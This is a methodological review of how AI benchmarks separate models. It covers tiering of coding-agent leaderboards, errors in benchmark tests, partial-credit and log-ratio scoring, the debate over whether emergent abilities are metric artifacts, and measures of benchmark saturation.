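Dong and colleagues sort the agents on a leaderboard into tiers to see which differences are real. They go down the ranking from the best agent and start a new tier whenever an agent scores significantly worse than the leader of the current one. They judge significance by shuffling the agents' names within each task many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. They test all pairs together, which keeps the chance of even one false split at about 5 percent.

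In September 2024, the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten scores spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier, and those on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of desktop software, formed two. No two agents ranked next to each other differed significantly on any of the three leaderboards.

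On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 6.3 points, but the largest gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.4 points. Halving the detectable gap requires four times as many tasks, so detecting a 1.4-point gap with the same probability would require roughly 10,000 tasks.

Each agent still failed about a fifth of the tasks, and the top ten together solved 91 percent. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the leading agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, which leaves 164 that can affect a comparison. It also reports that changing the software around a model can move its score by up to 29.8 points, more than the spread of the top thirty entries. A correlation between two leaderboards may therefore partly reflect that software.

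### Errors in the tests

SWE-bench uses tests that the original developers wrote to check one particular fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write stricter tests. In one task, a program has to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test checked only text passwords, so 25 patches that don't convert other kinds of password passed. Across all tasks, the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests wrongly required details of the reference solution, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them.

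Dong and colleagues used these stricter tests as the standard and found that 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing patches were wrong. The share ranged from 10.8 to 23.2 percent across agents, and the differences beyond sampling noise had a spread of about 2 points. If the share were the same for every agent, correcting for it would lower all scores in proportion and leave correlations unchanged. A 2-point spread would barely matter among agents whose scores run from 20 to 80 percent, but it matters a great deal at the top of the leaderboard, where neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

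Better tests separated a leading group from the rest but left neighbouring agents tied. With the corrected verdicts, the top tier among the best thirty agents shrank from 23 agents to five. The correction also reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, which suggests that much of the reshuffling among neighbours was noise. Yu and colleagues instead treat the reshuffled leaderboard as a sign that weak tests had misranked the agents. An earlier set of added tests rejected only 105 patches but still changed the positions of 24 of the thirty agents.

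Tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the problem description never mentions. If no model could fairly pass any of the 82, the real ceiling would be about 84 percent. Some models pass such tests because they saw the original fix in training, so scores near the ceiling partly measure memorization.

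OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Pass rates had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3 percent. Yu and colleagues also found that harder tasks don't have better tests. Their stricter tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

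The problem extends beyond programming. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Dong and colleagues cite an error rate of about one in six from the audit's OSWorld runs. In robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of thirteen automatic judges of robot success reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that when a model never passes in many attempts, evaluators should suspect the task or the grader before the model.

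### Credit beyond the reference

For tasks that measure a positive quantity J, such as a runtime, Dong and colleagues propose a score that compares the run with a baseline and a reference solution:

score = log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)

They raise negative scores to 0, lower scores above 3 to 3, and give 0 to any run that fails the validity check. The benchmark's result is the average score over tasks. Suppose a program originally takes 100 seconds, and 50 seconds after an expert improves it.

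| Agent's runtime | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference only | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 seconds | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 seconds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12.5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each halving of the runtime adds 1 until the score reaches the limit. The logarithm is needed because the score should not depend on the unit of measurement, and two improvements in a row should earn the sum of their separate credits. It also gives the same result whether the benchmark records runtimes or speeds. On a linear scale, the 5-second run would score 1.9 if the benchmark recorded runtime and 19 if it recorded speed.

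The limit of 3 keeps a single task from dominating the average. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert had made the program only 0.1 percent faster, so an agent that made it 10 percent faster would score about 95. Without the limit, that task would account for a third of the total score.

Graded credit helped most clearly on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests. Its official score, average contest performance, separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten fell into one tier. Adding partial credit for runs below the median did not change this, but adding credit for runs above it restored all three tiers, because nearly half of the runs had beaten the median. With only 40 tasks, the third tier is less certain than the second.

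### Raising the bar

The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to make it harder. Dong and colleagues tested one way of doing this on ALE-Bench, keeping the tasks but moving the pass mark. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Score | Tiers in top ten, earlier models | Earlier models with zero on every task | Tiers in top ten, later models | Later models with zero on every task |
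|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
| Pass mark tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark at the contest winner's level separated the best new models slightly better but gave 89 percent of the earlier ones the minimum score. The mark that worked best for the earlier models left the later top ten tied. Six pass marks per task did as well as the continuous score, which fits the theory that a few extra levels recover much of what a single pass mark loses. The experiment doesn't cover new versions of a benchmark that also add new tasks. Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 later models, but the tier counts were the same for the 32 whose dates they could verify.

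Across all 95 later models, the pass/fail ranking agreed with the models' contest ratings almost as well as the clipped log-ratio ranking did (Kendall's τ of 0.91 and 0.94), and the difference could be due to chance. The pass/fail agreement fell to 0.61 when the pass mark was set at the contest winner's result. A pass/fail benchmark with many tasks of varied difficulty can therefore rank a wide range of models well and still fail to separate the best ten.

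### Where graded credit did not help

Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other benchmarks whose released runs include graded results. The table shows the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven on SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 48% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
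| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| METR's tasks | 4% | same as pass/fail | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | 11% | same as pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring by competition medals already separated the best agents, and graded credit distinguished one fewer tier. The competitions' metrics produce a few extreme values, which add noise to an average. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released task scores capped at the reference score, but so few runs exceeded the reference that removing the cap would have added little.

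SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous but separated the models worst of all. It is a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of one over each result, so the lowest results have the most influence. A model that reaches twice the expert's speedup on three tasks and a twentieth of it on a fourth scores 0.19. A model that only matches the expert on the first three tasks and does equally badly on the fourth scores 0.17. A continuous score can hide most of a large difference between models if the average is badly chosen.

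Dong and colleagues also reran part of Terminal-Bench. Only 18 of its 89 tests compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and they found no such tests in smaller samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and a third benchmark. They gave four models three attempts at each of 13 tasks with this kind of test, and changed the tests only to print the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail results. All of their runs passed a task about speeding up an investment portfolio calculation, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, while the other two reached 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution.

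Such differences did little to improve the ranking. A statistical test distinguished four of the six pairs of models using the printed quantities, compared with three using pass/fail results alone. The evidence for the extra pair was weak (p = 0.031), and the test could not distinguish those two models when it used only passing runs. Three attempts per task may be too few, or different models may do best on different tasks.

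### Credit for unfinished tasks

The clipped log-ratio gives no credit to a run that fails the validity check, so it can't help when nearly every model fails. In that case, an evaluator needs to give credit for partial progress.

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives graded credit on 140 tasks that involve several Mac applications. Each task has two to seven checkpoints. For example, a request to create a calendar with three events has one checkpoint for the calendar and one for each event. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent meets, and a pass requires all of them. UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B each passed two of the 140 tasks (1.4 percent), but their checkpoint scores were 12.9 and 8.9 percent, respectively.

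Both scores include some credit for doing nothing. An agent can pass some checkpoints just by leaving existing files alone, and two set-ups that couldn't operate the computer still scored 4.9. After subtracting that 4.9 from both scores, the larger model scored about twice as much as the smaller one. The difference is plausible, since the larger model also passed more of the benchmark's single-application tasks (about 16 versus 12 percent, calculated from the published totals).

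The same published figures allow a rough test of whether partial credit strengthens correlations. In the simplest set-up, 13 models passed fewer than 8 percent of the multi-application tasks. Across these models, the correlation between pass rates on multi-application and single-application tasks is 0.82. Replacing the multi-application pass rate with checkpoint scores gives a correlation of 0.83. Partial credit broke ties between individual models but barely changed the correlation, though 13 models on one benchmark are too few to settle the question.

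Robotics offers stronger evidence that partial credit makes comparisons more efficient. Telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per robot control program (*Physical AI*, 2026), but evaluations on real robots often have 10 to 60. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of control programs using a rule that can end the comparison early. The rule starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by 1 + ξ × (new program's score − old program's score), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts as it goes. The comparison ends when the evidence value reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false positive below 5 percent.

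If both programs fail a trial, a pass/fail score multiplies the evidence by 1, so the evaluator learns nothing about which is better. With partial credit, the same trial multiplies the evidence by 1.25 if the new program completed three quarters of the subtasks, the old one completed a quarter, and ξ is 0.5. Snyder and colleagues set the subtasks in advance and weighted them equally.

They report needing up to 70 percent fewer trials, but part of that reduction comes from stopping early. The effect of the score alone is clearer in the totals for an older statistical method, which they applied to both kinds of score. In simulation, that method needed 1,510 runs with pass/fail results and 604 with partial credit. On real robots, it needed 426 and 260. In two of the five real-robot tasks, only partial credit produced a decision within the limit of 50 trials per program. One task in simulation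 and one on real robots stayed undecided under either score.

A language model can write checkpoints for a benchmark that has none. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had one model write a checklist for each task and another mark each item from the log of the run. Three failed runs of one task scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. When people chose the better of two runs, the checklist scores matched their choice 73 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a single overall rating by the same judge model.

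But a judge model adds its own error. When Qin and colleagues replaced their judge with another model, the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.615. If we treat 0.615 as the reliability of one run's score, then by Spearman's formula, measurement error multiplies the score's correlation with another variable by 0.78, about the same loss as splitting a perfectly measured score at its median. On SWE-bench Verified, the checklist gave the successful and the failed run the same score in 58 of 74 pairs, because the logs often lacked the evidence that the official tests use.

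### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

A high average score can hide one fault that makes the work useless to the user. In the run that Qin and colleagues scored at 0.9, the log supported every item on the checklist, but the saved file failed the official test. Partial credit can also change which system looks better. In MacAgentBench, GPT-5.4 passed 45.0 percent of the multi-application tasks with one agent framework and 41.4 percent with another, but its checkpoint score was higher with the second (59.3 against 56.3). These gaps could be due to chance, but pass rates matter more to someone choosing a framework to complete whole tasks.

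Checkpoints can also reward the route the designer expected. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores the process behind a software fix partly by its similarity to earlier successful runs of the same task. It classifies 10.7 percent of passing runs as lucky, with repeated blind attempts or no checking. Ranking its eight models by process quality instead of pass rate moves some of them by as many as five places. An agent that found a new and better route could lose points under this scoring. MacAgentBench reduces that risk by inspecting the state of the computer after the run, regardless of the steps taken.

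How agents rank under graded credit also depends on the weights. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) divides the repair of a slow database program into finding the cause (0.25), reducing the number of queries (0.35), preserving the data (0.20) and passing the tests (0.20). An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but damages the data scores 0.60, while one that finds the cause and changes nothing scores 0.45. Many database owners would prefer the second agent, and swapping the weights for reducing queries and preserving data would rank it first.

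Scoring even a single measured quantity requires a choice of scale. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) ask agents to improve training algorithms and score them by how much of the distance to a perfect result they close. One submission lowered a model's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, where a perfect score is 1. That closes 71 percent of the distance on the raw scale but 30 percent on a logarithmic scale. Chi and colleagues use the logarithmic scale because their other likelihood-based tasks already do. Dong and colleagues' limit of 3 was also arbitrary, so they varied it from 2 to no limit and found that the number of tiers on ALE-Bench did not change.

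These objections matter less in a study of how abilities are related. A researcher who wants to know whether deception draws on planning may learn more from how far each model got than from whether it finished, especially if most attempts fail at a last step that has nothing to do with planning. But if two tests both give partial credit for generic steps, such as opening the right file, their scores may correlate because of those steps, even if the abilities of interest are unrelated.

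Dong and colleagues recommend first reporting the share of runs that pass the validity check, then the average quality score, with cost as a separate figure. Six of the tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by a factor of 7.3 in the median amount of text they processed per run. Users would want to know this, but it is a poor measure of quality. When the researchers combined quality and cost in a single score on ALE-Bench, the ranking of the later models correlated negatively with their contest ratings (−0.35).

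Dong and colleagues' quality score still gives zero to every failed run, so a benchmark near its floor also needs a checkpoint score beside the pass rate, as in MacAgentBench. They offer no solution for written reports and similar work that people grade against a list of criteria, which may have neither a clear validity check nor a single quantity to measure.

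## Training experiments and reanalyses: whether sudden abilities are made by the metric

A pass mark that hides differences between models can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Suppose models improve steadily as they grow, and an evaluation records only whether each one reaches a fixed mark. All the models below the mark get the same score, and so do all the models above it. On a plot of score against size, the ability seems to appear suddenly at the size where models reach the mark. The tied scores also weaken the correlation with another test.

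The table shows both effects in an invented family of models. Each tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. The test has 100 problems with ten-token answers.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Expected exact matches out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
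| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 36.8 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model to the last. The two smallest models both score zero on exact match, even though one makes about a third fewer errors than the other. The third model would also score zero about one time in six.

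In this family, a finer score would separate the small models. But if an ability really does appear suddenly, the models below the jump don't have it, so a finer score would show no further differences among them. The dispute over sudden abilities therefore affects how much a finer score can strengthen weak correlations.

### The claim and the reply

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes a case from other work published in 2022. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 1 percent of the time, one with 13 billion 8 percent, and one with 175 billion 80 percent.

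In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that such jumps may come from how researchers measure performance. They named three causes: a metric that distorts steady changes in the per-token error rate, a test too small to detect rare successes, and too few large models on the plot.

The addition example fits this explanation. If a model gets each of three digits right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 percent. Per tenfold increase in size, whole-answer accuracy rose three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, but digit accuracy rose somewhat more slowly between the second and third.

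Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to change, add or delete to reach the right answer. Performance on this measure improved steadily with model size.

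They then kept exact match and generated more test problems. On this larger test, every model in the family scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the p^L formula for exact match predicts. A larger test can therefore lift models off a floor without changing the metric, although it may need to be very large. An evaluator needs about 23,000 problems per model to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 0.1 percent success rate from a 0.2 percent one.

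BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 220 tasks on which earlier papers had reported many emergent abilities. In a list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence, and two of them accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Those two were exact string match and multiple choice grade, which is ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The share is hard to interpret on its own, because a metric used for many BIG-Bench tasks would also account for many of the reported cases.

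Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on LaMDA, a family of Google models with public outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, they trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a group of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly.

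These vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument concerns the cases reported so far.

### Objections to the 2023 analysis

Berti and colleagues think the reply claims too much. They point out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong digit. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to measure how well a model adds, but a weaker objection to the original argument, which requires only a score that follows the error rate per token.

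Berti and colleagues next object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plot from the larger test sets. A rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent can look gentle on such an axis, but they consider it a large jump by any standard. Data from four models can't settle whether the rise is gradual or abrupt. The first two steps up in size are each a factor of about four or five, but the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and most of the rise falls in that gap.

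The survey also lists tasks, including French-to-English translation and questions about chemical elements, on which Wei and colleagues still found sharp rises under metrics that allow partial credit. But these metrics can also distort scores. BLEU, the usual translation metric, counts matching runs of up to four words, so a steady fall in the error rate per word can produce a curve that turns sharply upwards. Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation that ROUGE-L-Sum, another partial-credit metric, can also produce sharp rises.

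The last objection is to the emergence score that the 2023 paper used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Apart from a sign for direction, the formula is

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes)

Berti and colleagues give an example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 points and the median step between successive models is 10, so the emergence score is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. They call the rise a clear jump and object that its emergence score is far below a cutoff of 100. They attribute that cutoff to the 2023 paper, but the paper's text does not state it.

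The emergence score can be high even when models improve steadily, which is a more serious problem than the choice of cutoff. Ten models that improve in nine equal steps get a score of 9, higher than the four models with the obvious jump. A floor can also inflate the score. If five models score 25.0, 25.3, 25.1, 25.4 and 40 percent on a four-option test, the median step is 0.3 points of noise, so the emergence score is 50. These problems make Schaeffer and colleagues' count of at most 5 metrics with possible emergence, which is based on this score, weaker evidence than their rescoring of fixed outputs.

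### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss, which is the average loss per token on the training text. They used loss because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved versions of each on twelve English and Chinese datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

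On eight datasets, performance rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

The flat stretch weakened some of the correlations. The absolute rank correlation between performance and loss was 0.80 on MMLU and 0.83 on C-Eval, but about 0.95 or higher on each of the other ten datasets. On a four-option test, the scores of models at the floor differ only by luck, so their order is random.

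Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the right answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and it can halve that by spreading its probability evenly across the options, without getting any better at identifying the right answer. A continuous score can therefore differ between models that have equally little of the ability being tested.

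The test does not rule out a hidden steady improvement. Du and colleagues did not try continuous scores on GSM8K, where a model has to get a whole chain of calculations right and the metric is most likely to create a jump. Both of their continuous scores also depend on how a model divides its probability among the offered answers. In the 2024 study of five scores described earlier, such scores followed compute much less closely than the log-likelihood of the right answer.

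Models may also have to learn the format of multiple-choice questions before they can show what they know. That could explain a jump on MMLU, but it doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets with a flat stretch are harder.

Further evidence comes from an experiment, described in the survey, in which Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. They found sharp transitions in how well the models learned the biographies as model size or the share of biographies increased. The transitions also appeared in held-out loss, which has no pass mark.

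### The same size trained many times

Most plots of performance against model size include one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 200 random seeds at each size. A seed fixes the starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

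At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

A simple calculation shows how this can mislead. Suppose a run either succeeds or fails, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and the jump can appear at any of four places. In most of the other cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

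Exact match alone might have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous error score. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these values over answers. The two clusters remained. This is strong evidence that the metric alone does not explain the clusters on the addition task, because the score has no pass mark and the runs at each size differ only in their seeds.

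Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They made 80 copies this way and continued training each one on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mix, most copies scored close to zero. With 10 percent, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 percent or more. With more than 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around or above 25 percent. The copies trained with 10 percent also formed more than one cluster when scored by log-likelihood (p < 0.001).

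The accuracy gap here comes mostly from answer format. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25 percent on average, so a model that scores near zero is failing to name any of the options. The experiment shows that learning to answer in the right form can be all-or-nothing across runs, but it shows much less about exam knowledge.

Random seeds also affect correlations between tests. For a researcher studying how two abilities change with model size, the chance variation in a single training run is an error that adding test items can't remove. That variation is part of the models' true scores if the question is only about the particular models tested. When runs fall into two tight clusters, a pass mark between them loses little information, as with the trained-in secret discussed earlier.

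### Breakthroughs within one training run

Researchers can also save a model many times during training and look for when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two neighbouring saved versions, usually 1,000 training steps apart.

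The step at which this happened varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. This recovered most of the gain in probability, so the models had lacked the right attention patterns before the jump.

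Probability can exaggerate a jump even though it is a continuous score. Suppose that the log-odds of the right token, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other tokens combined, rise in equal steps from −6 to −3, 0 and 3. The probability then rises from 0.002 to 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, with most of the increase in the last two of the three equal steps.

Evidence on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence the second time it appears. The advantage was 0.022 nats (units of natural logarithm) after about 1 billion tokens of training and 9.7 nats after about 2 billion, by which point repetition made the right token roughly 16,000 times more probable. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found long flat stretches and sudden drops in the loss of small models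 trained on an artificial task. When they nudged the models' attention towards the correct pattern, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

All these models are small and the tasks are elementary, so the results establish that real jumps occur but not how common they are in large models. Even on a logarithmic scale, whether a change looks like a jump depends on the interval between measurements. The Pythia models' training doubled between 1 and 2 billion tokens, and more frequent measurements might show a steep but steady climb.

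Averages can hide jumps as well as create them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many sudden improvements on small groups of examples add up to a smooth total loss because they happen at different times. They look for these groups by clustering examples whose losses change together. In a model learning to add, the clusters matched the positions of the digits. Splitting each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters moved also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. A smooth benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that models gain each skill gradually.

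*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, describes networks trained on modular arithmetic whose accuracy on new problems stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply. The mechanism for solving the problems grows gradually during the flat period. Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers can't yet tell which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in the mechanism.

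### Smooth change, prediction and separation

The two sides often conflate three questions: whether an ability grows smoothly, whether anyone can predict its growth, and whether the score distinguishes between the models. Each experimental design provides evidence about only some of these.

| Design | Is the change smooth? | Can one predict it? | Does the score separate models? |
|---|---|---|---|
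| Rescoring the same outputs | Yes or no, at the sizes tested | Only if the researcher forecasts a model left out of the fit | Shows it directly |
| Enlarging the test | Reveals low success rates behind a zero | Gives nonzero rates to extrapolate from | Shows how many items the separation needs |
| Counting published jumps by metric | Indirect evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Creating a jump with a new metric | Shows that a metric can hide smooth change | No evidence | Shows that a metric can create ties |
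| Plotting saved versions against loss | Yes or no, under the scores used | Shows whether different sizes share a threshold | Shows it on each side of the threshold |
| Training many seeds per size | Distinguishes single runs from their average | Gives the odds of success, not the result of one run | Shows how far models of the same design differ |
| Following one run closely | Yes or no, at the spacing of the saved versions | Only if the forecast comes before the jump | Little evidence without other models |

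An abrupt change can be predictable. Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. Each suddenly learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each model, an attention head that looks at the previous token had formed earlier, typically 975 steps before the jump. The order in which these heads formed predicted the order of the jumps almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977). Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to 20 new models in two new settings. The jump fell inside the predicted interval in 19 of the 20.

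The warning sign was not always reliable. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the head formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that also required early signs of copying gave none. Changing the learning rate or the batch size could more than double the time between the warning and the jump. Researchers also have to know in advance which internal part to watch, and for most abilities they don't. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all other evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at finished training runs.

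Smooth change can be hard to predict. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of leaderboard results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. But the curves were wavy, and beyond a certain size the gains became unpredictable, with scores on some benchmarks even declining. The 2023 experiments on GPT-3 showed smooth curves through existing results but did not test whether results from smaller models could predict those of a larger one.

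Whether a pass/fail benchmark's total score separates models depends partly on the ability levels at which they jump from failing to passing each item. Even if every jump is sudden, the score can rank models well when the jumps are spread over the whole range of ability, as they are with a good mix of easy and hard items. If all the jumps come at the same level, models on the same side of it tie.

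## Surveys of leaderboards: how common ceilings, floors and unreliable rankings are

By one measure, the best models score almost the same on nearly half of the language-model benchmarks in common use. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports on new models and from widely cited papers. They rated 29 as highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. These counts depend heavily on the measure of saturation used.

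### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are both too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but far below that limit, they call the benchmark stagnant. A five-way tie at 97 percent suggests saturation, and one at 8 percent suggests stagnation. A stagnant benchmark may separate models again after an advance such as reasoning models.

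Their index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of its standard error. The index is 1 when the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 count as high and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best scores 88 percent. The estimated standard error is √(0.0736/20 + 0.1056/20) = 0.095, so R is 0.04 ÷ 0.095 = 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which is high.

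Akhtar and colleagues use √n in place of the n in the usual standard error formula, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats 400 items as if they were 20. With the usual formula, the same two scores give an index of 0.03, which counts as low saturation. If the formula ignores the number of items, the index is 0.99.

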